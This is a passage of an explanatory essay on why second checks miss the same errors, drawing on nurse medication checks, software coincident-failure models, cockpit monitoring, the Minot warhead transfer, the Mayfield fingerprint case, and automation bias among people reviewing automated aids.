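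### Is the second nurse worth the time?

In the trial, a blind pair needed about 5 minutes more than a single nurse for each set of medicines (2.1 to 7.8 minutes). On the Sydney wards, a second check took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers originally estimated that second checks took 133 nursing hours a day at that hospital, based on 1,800 doses. Westbrook now estimates about 300 hours a day for a children's hospital with more than 3,000 doses. Both estimates cover only the second check and leave out the time nurses spend looking for a colleague and the interruption to that colleague's work.

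Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the unit recorded no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a patient-safety website, the hospital had already run four projects to make nurses follow the double-check procedure more closely, but medication errors had not fallen. A comparison like the unit's can miss a small rise in rare, serious errors, which are the main reason for the rule.

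The case against mandatory checks is strong for primed checks, which the Sydney rule produced in practice. It is weaker for blind checks by experienced nurses, who cut the share of missed errors in the trial from 37 to 17.5 per cent. But nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that blind checks were not feasible on a busy ward, and there were only 36 blind checks among 3,563 doses, which suggests they were right. A hospital could reserve blind checks for a few dangerous drugs, as ISMP recommends, and avoid pairing two novices.

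The trial compared blind pairs with single nurses and not with primed pairs, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from working blind. It also didn't include one nurse checking everything twice, which Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, want hospitals to consider. Such a nurse would repeat any misunderstanding of the order, but couldn't defer to or rely on a colleague. Comparing pairs with a nurse who checks twice would be especially useful for early-career nurses, who found 73 per cent of errors alone and 67 per cent in pairs.

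## Why do two people miss the same error?

Two people who never compare notes, like the nurses in the blind pairs, can still miss the same errors because some errors are hard for anyone to see. When the two are in contact, the checker may also expect the work to be right, defer to the person who did it, or count on somebody else to look. Sometimes nobody makes the check at all. All of these raise the conditional failure probability, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

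### Errors that are hard for everyone

The mathematics of shared difficulty comes from software engineering. When a program has to be extremely reliable, several teams may write it separately from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why even versions written by teams that never meet probably won't fail independently.

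Their model gives each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. A randomly chosen version, running on a random input, fails with a probability equal to the average of θ. Two randomly chosen versions both fail on a particular input with probability θ × θ, because the teams worked separately. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², and

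average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the first term on the right. This is true only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same equation applies to people looking for errors. Suppose half of all errors are easy to find and half are hard, and each checker misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 38 per cent of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 20 per cent of errors overall, so if their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss 4 per cent. Instead, they both miss 0.04 per cent of the easy errors and 14.44 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 7.24 per cent. The extra 3.24 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across errors,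 0.18².

The second checker in this example misses 36 per cent of the errors the first missed, although he is equally careful and knows nothing about the first checker. This is because the first checker has already found nearly all the easy errors, so 95 per cent of those left are hard. The formula used for the nurses gives a degree of dependence of 20 per cent, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels.

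When failures are rare, even slight differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase how often versions fail together. In one illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, no software version fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and no input defeats more than 10 per cent of versions. The average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. Their figures imply that when one version fails, a second fails on the same input about 3 per cent of the time, roughly 145 times its usual rate. With these differences in difficulty, it takes 17 versions to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1 in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

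Eckhardt and Lee invented those figures because nobody had measured how difficulty varies between inputs. But programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and in a million tests, two or more versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. THERP's low dependence level of 5 per cent is more pessimistic than the illustration, where the degree of dependence is about 3 per cent.

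The two checkers in the example already work separately and conscientiously, so neither secrecy nor a stricter rule would help them. Making the hard errors easier to see would help. If the miss rate for those errors halved, from 38 to 19 per cent, the share of all errors that both checkers miss would fall from 7.24 to 1.8 per cent. If the checkers instead caught every easy error, that share would fall only to 7.22 per cent.

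Another remedy is to choose a checker who finds different errors hard to spot. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to software versions developed by different methods and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. With two methods, the joint failure probability is the product of the two average failure probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. This covariance can be zero and, unlike a variance, it can also be negative.

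In the checking example, suppose that the second checker uses a method that misses 20 per cent of errors of either sort. Both people then miss 4 per cent of errors, as if they were independent. If his method instead misses 38 per cent of the errors that the first checker finds easy and 2 per cent of those that the first finds hard, both miss only 0.76 per cent. His overall accuracy is no better than before in either case. Real methods will seldom complement each other this well, but a second checker who measures a setting with his own instrument is more likely to complement the first check than one who rereads the same dial.

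Littlewood and Miller also point out that programs and inputs are interchangeable in the model. If people differ in skill, one person who faces two errors will miss both more often than independence predicts, just as two people who face the same error will both miss it more often if errors differ in difficulty. Differences in skill may explain some of the dependence that Yang and Park found between the student operators' steps.

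The model describes averages over many pairs of people. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. A manager who knew the checkers' habits well could therefore do better than the average by pairing people who tend to miss different errors.

### What the checker expects, and whom he is checking

An airliner has two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In a NASA report, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) recorded how often this happens on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights by three airlines from the cockpit and noted every departure from the written procedures that he could see, however small. He counted 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. Someone, usually the other pilot, corrected 18 per cent of them.

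The rate varied enormously with the type of deviation.

| Type of deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong configuration of systems or flight controls | 62 | 32 |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 |
| Omitted verification | 113 | 1 |

Pilots mostly corrected deviations that had a visible result, such as a switch in the wrong position. An omitted verification leaves nothing to see, and the other pilot almost never pointed it out.

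Rank also mattered. Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9 per cent of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while first officers who were monitoring corrected 12.1 per cent of captains' deviations. Dismukes and Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or mentioned fewer of those they noticed. They point out that a first officer who keeps mentioning harmless deviations may make the cockpit tense. The remedy depends on the cause. A first officer who has seen the mistake but stays quiet needs a rule or a captain that makes it easy to speak, and wouldn't be helped by better eyesight or a blind check.

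The overall figure of 18 per cent understates how well pilots deal with serious errors. Berman recorded even trivial deviations, and 89 per cent of those in a sample of 31 flights had no discernible consequence. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier study of airline flights in which crews caught 36 per cent of errors and a simulator study in which they dealt with 63 per cent. Only one observer recorded the deviations, so it is unknown how many a second observer would have recorded.

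Some of the failures were serious, however. On 11 flights the approach to the runway was unstable, for example because the aircraft was too fast. Under the airlines' rules, crews had to abandon such an approach if they had not stabilised it by a set height. Eight crews were still unstable at that height but landed anyway, and the monitoring pilots left out required callouts. All eight aircraft became stable before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet up.

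Pilots can carry out a checklist and still miss an error because they expect each item to be set correctly. On 43 occasions a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, or gave the required answer when the item was wrongly set. One captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. Swain and Guttmann had described the same failure in nuclear plants. Checklists may encourage it, because the required answer is nearly always the same and a pilot can recite it from habit.

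All 121 people on board a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus died in August 2005 after the pilots missed the same error three times. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressurisation on manual. The pilots failed to notice this in their preflight procedure and in two later checklists. They then mistook the low cabin pressure warning for a different alarm and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed.

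Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch the omission. These figures can't be used to estimate the conditional probability that a checklist fails once a crew has forgotten a task, because they exclude flights that didn't crash, including those on which a checklist caught the omission.

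When two people share responsibility for a check, both can make less effort. In an experiment on social loafing, Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could, wearing blindfolds and headphones so that they couldn't tell what others were doing. Students made 82 per cent as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74 per cent when they believed five others were. Shouting is very different from checking, but the early-career nurses who found fewer errors in pairs than alone seem to have behaved in much the same way.

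A person can also share responsibility for a check with a machine. The most common monitoring deviation in the cockpit study, with 137 cases, was a late or missing "one thousand feet to go", which a pilot should call out as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. An automatic chime sounds at about the same point and the autopilot normally levels the aircraft, so a pilot who forgets the call seldom has a problem as a result. He loses this protection only when someone has entered the wrong altitude.

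Checkers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The factory inspectors in the THERP handbook did worst with rare defects, and laboratory experiments have reproduced the effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. But Fleck and Mitroff later found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer.

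Every checker misses a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This effect alone raises the basic failure probability of each check and is not dependence. But rarity can also make the second check depend on the first, because a good first check leaves fewer errors for the second checker to find. Suppose that one item in ten contains an error and that checkers perform like the people in the tool search. The first checker misses 16 per cent of the errors and removes the rest, so fewer than 2 per cent of the items that reach the second checker contain one. Once she is used to that rate, she may miss nearly 30 per cent of the remaining errors. The pair would then miss between 4 and 5 per cent of all errors, compared with 2.6 per cent if she also missed 16 per cent.

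In the cockpit study, pilots on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, compared with 14.2 for pilots who had flown together before. This gives some reason to doubt that strangers check each other better than colleagues who trust each other, though there were only eight first flights and the difference was of marginal statistical significance. Unfamiliar partners may defer to each other less but coordinate worse, and an airline needs pilots to both check each other and coordinate.

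### The warheads that nobody looked for

On 30 August 2007, the crew of a B-52 bomber unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads under the aircraft's left wing from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles out of Minot, and the aircraft should have carried twelve missiles with dummy payloads, six on each of two pylons (frames that attach to the wings).

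Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* for the Air Force drew on interviews with more than 70 witnesses and traced the mistake to a change of plan. The munitions squadron had originally scheduled two pylons, G2203 and G2377. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff then replaced G2203 with a pylon whose components were closer to their expiry dates. They prepared the replacement for the flight and left the warheads in G2203. But the squadron's informal meeting slides still listed G2203, and the error spread from them to the wing's official schedule. The team that fetched G2203 on the morning of 29 August was following that schedule.

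Several people were then responsible for checking what the missiles contained. The table combines Raaberg's findings, the Defense Science Board's description of the procedure, and the list of failures that Air Force generals confirmed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

| Who had to check | What they did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Team that opened the shelter: every missile inside, before any other work | Did not complete the check | The schedule and, by one account, a colleague's word |
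| Tow drivers: the payload, before attaching the trailer | Neither driver checked | The belief that the load was harmless; a custom of relying on the team's check |
| Munitions control: the pylon's status, before approving the move | Approved it without looking | The custom of not checking at that point |
| Crew chief at the aircraft: the payload, before accepting it | Did not check | Not stated |
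| Bomber's radar navigator: all twelve missiles | Looked at one missile, on the correctly prepared pylon | A spot check |
| Aircraft commander: that the navigator had checked every missile | Did not confirm it or make the required log entry | Not stated |

The official accounts differ on the crew chief. The Defense Science Board includes him among the people who had to verify the payload, but Raaberg doesn't discuss such a check, and the Air Force left it out of its public list of five errors. Raaberg says the crew who attached the pylons to the bomber had no duty to look for warheads. They had to confirm that each missile's safety indicator read "safe", and they did.

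None of the skipped checks was difficult. To identify a payload, a person shines a flashlight through a small window in the missile and reads a label. The Defense Science Board estimated that checking a whole shelter should take about 45 minutes. The team opened the shelter containing G2203 at 8:49 and had removed the pylon by 9:12. To save time, crews at the base had made a habit of attaching the trailer during the inspection.

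One member of the team told Raaberg that he hadn't seen anyone use a flashlight or a checklist on G2203, so he asked whether it was "good to go". A colleague said it was. Other witnesses contradicted his account of who was supposed to do the check. The driver who towed the other pylon admitted that he had skipped his check because he was sure of the load. He was right, and his pylon carried two paper signs that identified it as ready for the flight. G2203 had no signs, and nobody mentioned the difference.

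One person did notice the error. While the team was still at the shelters, a woman in the shop that prepared missiles for these flights told a colleague by telephone that G2203 hadn't been through her shop and wasn't ready. He promised to get back to her. He couldn't find G2203 in a shared-drive schedule, which supported her account. He called a man at the shelter, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the shop chief had written G2203 on a whiteboard. Another schedule and the notes on the whiteboard agreed, so he let the move go ahead without calling her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move.

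His three confirmations, from the man at the shelter, the second schedule and the whiteboard, probably all came from the same meetings and slides, so they amounted to one source. The woman who objected knew which missiles her shop had worked on, and that knowledge didn't come from the schedule. Counting opinions favoured the wrong answer here, as a majority vote does in Eckhardt and Lee's model when most of the programs fail on the same input.

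Munitions control also had its own database, which would have shown the warheads. The controller, who gave his approval at 9:25, told Raaberg that it wasn't common practice to consult the database when a pylon moved.

The last chance to catch the mistake was the radar navigator's check the next morning. The Department of Defense (2007) said at a press briefing that the navigator had made only a spot check, on the right-hand pylon. Six of the twelve missiles had warheads, so checking one missile at random would have revealed the mistake half the time, while checking one on each pylon would have been certain to reveal it.

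According to a U.S. Air Force timeline, the ground crew at Barksdale finished unloading the pylons at 8:37 that evening and had identified the warheads by 8:50, about 36 hours after the team at Minot opened the first shelter. The Barksdale crew also had every reason to expect harmless missiles, but they checked and quickly found the error. Difficulty or expectation alone would therefore probably not have made the earlier checks fail, had people made them.

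People skipped the checks partly because everyone believed that the missiles were harmless, and checking for warheads seemed pointless if there were none. The procedure still required the checks for such loads, because they were meant to establish which kind of load it was. The Defense Science Board also found that some crews didn't think the instruction to "verify which payload is installed" required them to look. By then, the Air Force had dropped an older rule that crews compare serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover.

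About 25 people failed in some duty, according to Raaberg's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. The Air Force scheduled these inspections up to 18 months ahead, and commanders could put forward their best people. In an unannounced test on 25 June 2007, however, a two-person crew failed on opening a shelter and checking the missiles. The sergeant in that crew was also on the team that fetched G2203 two months later.

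The Defense Science Board recommended storing nuclear and harmless missiles in separate buildings, and again requiring signatures and serial numbers at each handover. Separate storage is the stronger measure because it prevents the mix-up even when nobody is suspicious of a routine load. The value of serial numbers depends on what people check them against. The schedule listed G2203, so checking the number against it would have confirmed the mistake. People would have found the mistake by checking the pylon's build-up sheet, which lists the warheads inside.

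### How much can one number say?

A measured conditional failure probability gives the right joint failure probability whatever causes the dependence, but it becomes unreliable when an organisation changes its procedures or adds another checker.

Three hypothetical workplaces differ only in what causes the dependence between their first and second checkers. In each, the first checkers miss 20 per cent of errors and the second checkers miss 36.2 per cent of those, so 7.24 per cent of errors survive both checks. The degree of dependence is 20 per cent in all three.

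| Why second checkers miss more than 20% | What would reduce surviving errors to 4% | Share of remaining errors that a third checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the errors are hard for everyone, as in the earlier example | A second method, equally accurate, that finds hard and easy errors equally often | 38% |
| They see the first checker's approval and look less carefully | Hiding the approval | 36%, if one approval affects them as much as two |
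| On one job in five, nobody after the first checker looks | Making sure that they look | 65% |

None of these remedies would help in the other two workplaces. The effect of adding a third checker also differs between the workplaces. Where people skip checks, a third checker catches few more errors, because most of the errors that get past two checkers are in jobs that the later checkers don't look at. An analyst who knew only that dependence was 20 per cent could not predict any of this.

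THERP's general equation, p + a(1 − p), exactly fits the workplace with skipped checks, where *a* is the share of jobs on which the second person doesn't look and p is his miss rate when he does. If training halves everyone's miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent, the share of errors reaching the second checker that he misses falls only from 36 to 28 per cent, because training doesn't help on the jobs he skips. If the dependence instead arises because some errors are harder to spot, and training halves the miss rate for hard and easy errors alike, that share also halves, from 36 to 18 per cent.

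In the handbook's equations, a checker's skill has little effect on the estimated chance of a miss when dependence is high. That is reasonable for a checker who copies the first person's answer or doesn't look, but not when the errors are merely hard to see. Eckhardt and Lee had a related objection to models of software that used a single correlation coefficient. They doubted that one number could capture how the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input.

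The six checks at Minot show how much an estimate of missed errors depends on identifying why the checks fail. If the checks had been independent and each had missed 1 warhead in 10, all six together would have missed 1 in a million. Swain and Guttmann's rule for routine checks, which gives no credit beyond the second checker, gives 1 in 20. But if crews skipped every check on loads they believed harmless, they would have missed every warhead in those loads. An analyst could not have used the official inspections to choose between these figures, because the crews knew that the inspectors were coming.

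## Does hiding the first result make a check independent?

Forensic laboratories have argued about blind checks since 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack to an innocent man and other experts confirmed the match.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) examines how the FBI Laboratory came to match the print to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

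An FBI computer system that held the prints of more than 47 million people listed the 20 most similar prints, and Mayfield's was fourth. The table follows the report's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*.

| Who looked | What he or they already knew | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, FBI supervisor | An identification number and which finger it was | Match |
| Michael Wieners, unit chief, while Green was still working | Green thought he might have a match | It looked good |
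| John Massey, retired examiner on contract | An FBI colleague had identified the print | Match |
| Wieners again | Green and Massey agreed | Accepted their explanations of the differences |
| Two colleagues, informally | At least one knew of Green's identification | Saw differences, didn't finish |
| Spanish police laboratory | The FBI's identification | Negative |
| Kenneth Moses, court-appointed expert | The FBI's identification, which the court was reviewing | Match |

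The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Moses testified on 19 May, and on the same day the FBI learned that Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went home the next day.

The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to say whether hiding Green's result from Massey would have helped. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes, but he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and he waited for the original inked prints before deciding. Wieners, however, admitted that his high regard for both men had biased his review. The investigators gave weight to Moses's agreement with the FBI, because he had no reason to defer to it. But Moses knew the FBI's result, so his agreement doesn't show what a blind examiner would have concluded. The Spanish laboratory also knew the FBI's result but rejected the match.

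Much of the bias came from Mayfield's own fingerprint. It resembled the print on the bag in up to 10 features, and once Green had seen it, he began to find further matching details in the unclear print from the bag. Five of the 15 points he listed had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. A blind verifier would have received the same two prints and could have made the same error. A lab can guard against this error by hiding the suspect's print until the examiner has recorded what he can see in the print from the crime scene. The FBI now requires examiners to work in that order.

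The print was also hard to judge. After Daoud's prints arrived, four FBI examiners with a combined 93 years' experience worked on it overnight and couldn't agree. One of them, whom Wieners had brought in because he had no part in the original identification, said it had no value for identification. The laboratory later identified the print as Daoud's.

### When the checker disagrees

One of the two informal examiners was troubled by clear details in the upper left of the print that didn't match Mayfield's finger. He thought he might have mentioned this to Green in passing. Nobody had asked him for a formal opinion, so his doubt had no effect, much like the telephone call from the missile shop at Minot.

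According to the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), an examiner in 2004 could choose his own verifier, and if the verifier formally declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could ask another without recording the refusal. Adding a verifier in this way makes a false match more likely to be confirmed. If a verifier wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches, a supervisor who tries a second one after each refusal will get 51 per cent of them confirmed.

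However, refusals were extremely rare. Wieners had not had to settle any disputes since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This may be because the first examiners were careful, knowing that someone would check their work, or because verifiers expected to agree and so found few problems. The record is consistent with both explanations.

The FBI has since introduced blind verification for cases that rest on a single print. A supervisor picks someone from another team, who receives an unmarked photograph of the print and doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion. Blind verifiers also receive prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, since otherwise they would know from the request that the first conclusion was a match. Examiners told the investigators that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion.

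The laboratory also had examiners blindly recheck 174 old identifications of the same kind as Mayfield's, and they confirmed every one. That result is reassuring, but blind verifiers could still reject up to 1.7 per cent of such identifications, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A blind check can lose its independence if the examiners later discuss their results. FBI examiners who disagree must discuss the case and try to reach agreement. In its assessment of the FBI Laboratory's responses, the Inspector General's office had warned that one examiner might persuade the other to change their conclusion, and suggested giving disputed prints to new examiners instead. The FBI kept the discussions but now records them and has someone blindly verify any resulting identification.

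### Experiments with misleading information

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts who had agreed to be tested at some unknown time in the next year. A colleague showed each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had judged a match in about 2000. Three of the five now called their pair a definite non-match, one said there was too little information, and one stood by his earlier decision. Two other experts, who were not told the false story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

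The experiment tested only five people, so the true share who would change their minds could be from 28 to 99 per cent. It also had no comparison group that re-examined old cases without the story. But ordinary inconsistency probably can't explain the result. In later research, a second examiner failed to repeat about 13 per cent of correct identifications. At that rate, at least four of five experts would change their minds about 1 time in 800, though this would be more likely if the prints were unusually difficult.

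The story was much stronger than anything a verifier normally hears, and it pushed the experts towards rejecting a match. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) used conditions closer to real verification. They gave 43 specialists the same six comparisons. One group saw conclusions attributed to an internationally known expert, another saw conclusions attributed to a competent examiner, and a third saw none. The specialists who saw conclusions became more reluctant to declare a match, which would help prevent false matches but would also miss true ones. Telling a checker the first result can therefore change their judgement without making them agree with it.

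Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite a study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. They want laboratories to abandon verification that isn't blind, because it can make an error look corroborated. We would expect more disagreement if blinding removes deference, but the increase doesn't measure how many errors are caught, because the second examiner may be the one who is wrong. Scurich and Albright also call for research into how well blind verification works.

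### What a blind second examiner would catch

Some of the best evidence comes from a 2011 study of fingerprint examiners by the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit. It was a "black box" study, which measures whether conclusions are right without considering how examiners reach them. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people about 0.1 per cent of the time, making six such errors in all. They wrongly excluded the true source 7.5 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of examiners made that mistake at least once.

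Because several examiners judged each pair separately, the researchers could work out that a blind check would have caught all six false matches and most of the false exclusions. But apart from the blind checks in single-print cases, the FBI requires verification only for identifications, so most exclusions are not checked by a second examiner. The FBI therefore concentrates its checking on false matches, the rarer error, presumably because a false match can send an innocent person to prison.

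The researchers later showed examiners some of the same prints again. The examiners repeated none of their four false matches but 30 per cent of their false exclusions. If the second attempt had been independent of the first, they would have repeated about 7.5 per cent. The degree of dependence is therefore roughly (0.30 − 0.075)/(1 − 0.075), or 24 per cent, which lies between THERP's moderate and high levels. Examiners may forget their first answer over time, like the handbook's taxpayer who redoes his sums the next day, but a smudged print is just as hard to read the second time.

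The examiner's effort matters as well as the clarity of the print. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners during difficult comparisons. Examiners who missed an identification that most others made had typically spent less time and looked at fewer parts of the print. A more thorough second examiner could catch some of these missed identifications, whether or not he knew the first result.

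Later studies give broadly similar results. In a palm print test summarised in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, 226 examiners made false matches at a rate of 0.7 per cent and false exclusions at 9.5 per cent. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) studied verification itself. The National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* reports that, with an independent reviewer, examiners made no false matches and missed 3 per cent of true ones.

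These rates may not carry over to casework. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) points out that the research comes largely from one group and that the examiners knew they were being tested. Six false matches are also too few to learn much from about rare lookalikes, which are more likely to turn up in a search through millions of prints.

A blind second examiner can repeat a false match because the comparison itself is deceptive, as in the varying-difficulty model. In a 2023 firearms test, about 280 examiners had to decide whether certain bullets came from a known gun. Three of the bullets came from a different gun, and 19 per cent of the answers about them were false matches. Large validation studies report error rates below 1 per cent, so an analyst who relied on them would expect a blind second examiner to repeat a false match less than 1 time in 100. For these three bullets,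 the figure would be about 1 in 5, even if the examiners never met.

In other cases, the second examiner lacks the information that would reveal the error. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* (2026) covers cases in which later fingerprint reports contradicted the first ones. In 23 of them, or 29 per cent, examiners had missed an identification because nobody had given them the right person's prints. For example, a court convicted James Blackmon in 1988 although examiners had excluded him as the source of a print from the murder scene. He went free in 2019, after examiners matched the print to another man. In 12 more cases, nobody had reported the fingerprint evidence that could have cleared the defendant. Blindly rechecking the original comparison would not have changed the outcome in either group.

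### Separation in nuclear plants

Guidance for American nuclear plants and Energy Department sites distinguishes three kinds of check by how far each separates the two people. In peer checking, a colleague stands beside the worker and confirms that he has the right component and the right action before the worker acts. Concurrent verification is more formal. Both people are at the equipment, and each separately confirms what it is and what should happen to it before one of them acts. In independent verification, the second person checks the equipment's condition for himself after the first has finished and left.

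Peer checking can stop an error before it happens, although it looks weakest by THERP's standards because the colleague hears and sees what the worker intends. Suppose that opening the wrong circuit breaker shuts down the reactor. A peer check that catches half of these mistakes in time will halve the shutdowns. A later check will prevent none, even if it finds 90 per cent of the mistakes. Plants therefore use concurrent verification when a mistake would do immediate or irreversible harm, and independent verification when there is time to correct it.

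Even independent verification is seldom blind in the forensic sense. The verifier's checklist usually gives the required position of each valve, so he knows what he should find, and hiding the first person's signature conceals very little. A plant could instead give him a list without the required positions, have him write down what he finds, and have someone else compare his entries with the required positions. He would then have to look at each valve to fill in the list.

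### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the first result | Deference and trust in a colleague's answer | Hard errors, misread instructions, reduced effort | Unmarked materials and a separate checker |
| Use another method or data source | Errors that are hard only for the first method | Faults that both methods share | Extra equipment, records or skill |
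| Measure instead of looking | Seeing what one expects to see | A wrong target value or a shared faulty instrument | Time and access |
| Separate the checks in time | Memory of the first attempt, passing fatigue or distraction | Whatever hasn't changed in the meantime | The error stays in place until the check |
| Plant known errors | Inattention when real errors are rare | Errors unlike the planted ones | Convincing cases and safeguards against mix-ups |

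Hiding the first result is often the change that takes the least extra work when a second person already repeats the whole task. Otherwise it can add a lot of work, as the nurses in blind pairs found. Much of the dependence can also remain, as it did in those pairs.

The THERP handbook gives a checker the most credit for measuring. Measuring removes much of the effect of expectation because the checker has to produce a number before he can agree with anything. He should use a different instrument from the first person, because a badly calibrated gauge would mislead both. A second data source helps in a similar way. At Minot, the munitions database listed warheads that the schedule didn't, and in the Mayfield case, Wieners concluded from Daoud's prints almost at once that the FBI was probably wrong.

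Planted errors give checkers a reason to expect that something may be wrong, and they let an organisation count how many errors its checkers miss. After the Mayfield case, an FBI review team proposed that up to a tenth of blind verifications should contain difficult non-matches. The laboratory dropped the idea because suitable prints were hard to find and took too long to prepare. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a similar programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which submits test cases that resemble ordinary police evidence down to the packaging, so examiners can't tell which cases are tests.

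Another version puts the suspect's print in a line-up with prints from people known to be innocent. A verifier who picks one of those has made an error. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports experiments with novices in which line-ups at the verification stage reduced wrong matches. A line-up might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification, because his print could easily have been the most similar one in any line-up.

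If an organisation plants 140 errors and its checkers miss 14, the miss rate is about 10 per cent, give or take 5 points, but only for errors like the planted ones. If those are easier to catch than the errors people really make, the figure is closer to a basic failure probability than to the conditional one that the analyst needs. Errors that have already got past a first person make better test material. A nuclear plant can't leave an emergency valve shut to see whether anyone notices, so it has to run such tests on simulators or training equipment.

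Measures that only separate two people do not help when both misread the same instruction. Suppose that 1 error in 10 comes from such an instruction, and that checkers miss 40 per cent of all other errors when they know the first result and 10 per cent when they don't. Hiding the result then lowers the share of errors that survive from 46 to 19 per cent. A second blind check, independent of the first for the other errors, lowers it to 10.9 per cent. Further checks of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

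To find these errors, someone has to test the outcome without relying on the instruction. For example, a procedure may tell an operator to return a valve to its "normal position", meaning open, but he takes it to mean shut. Anyone who checks the valve against the same procedure may well read it the same way. Running water through the pipe would expose the mistake, as long as the test comes after he has set the valve.

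## Do people catch the errors of the AI systems they review?

A person who reviews an AI system's output is checking a machine's work instead of another person's. Reviewers may miss the machine's errors because they trust it, or because the cases it gets wrong are also hard for people.

Psychologists call the first of these causes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments she ran with Kathleen Mosier's group in the 1990s, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information.

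### Flight simulations

In one of these experiments, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The aid gave no message for 6 of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on another 6 occasions. The students who used it knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

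Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41 per cent. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84), because the aid was usually right.

If the basic failure probability is 3 per cent and the conditional probability is 41 per cent, the degree of dependence is 39 per cent, between THERP's moderate and high levels. Shared difficulty explains none of this dependence, because both groups faced the same six events and the students without the aid found them easy.

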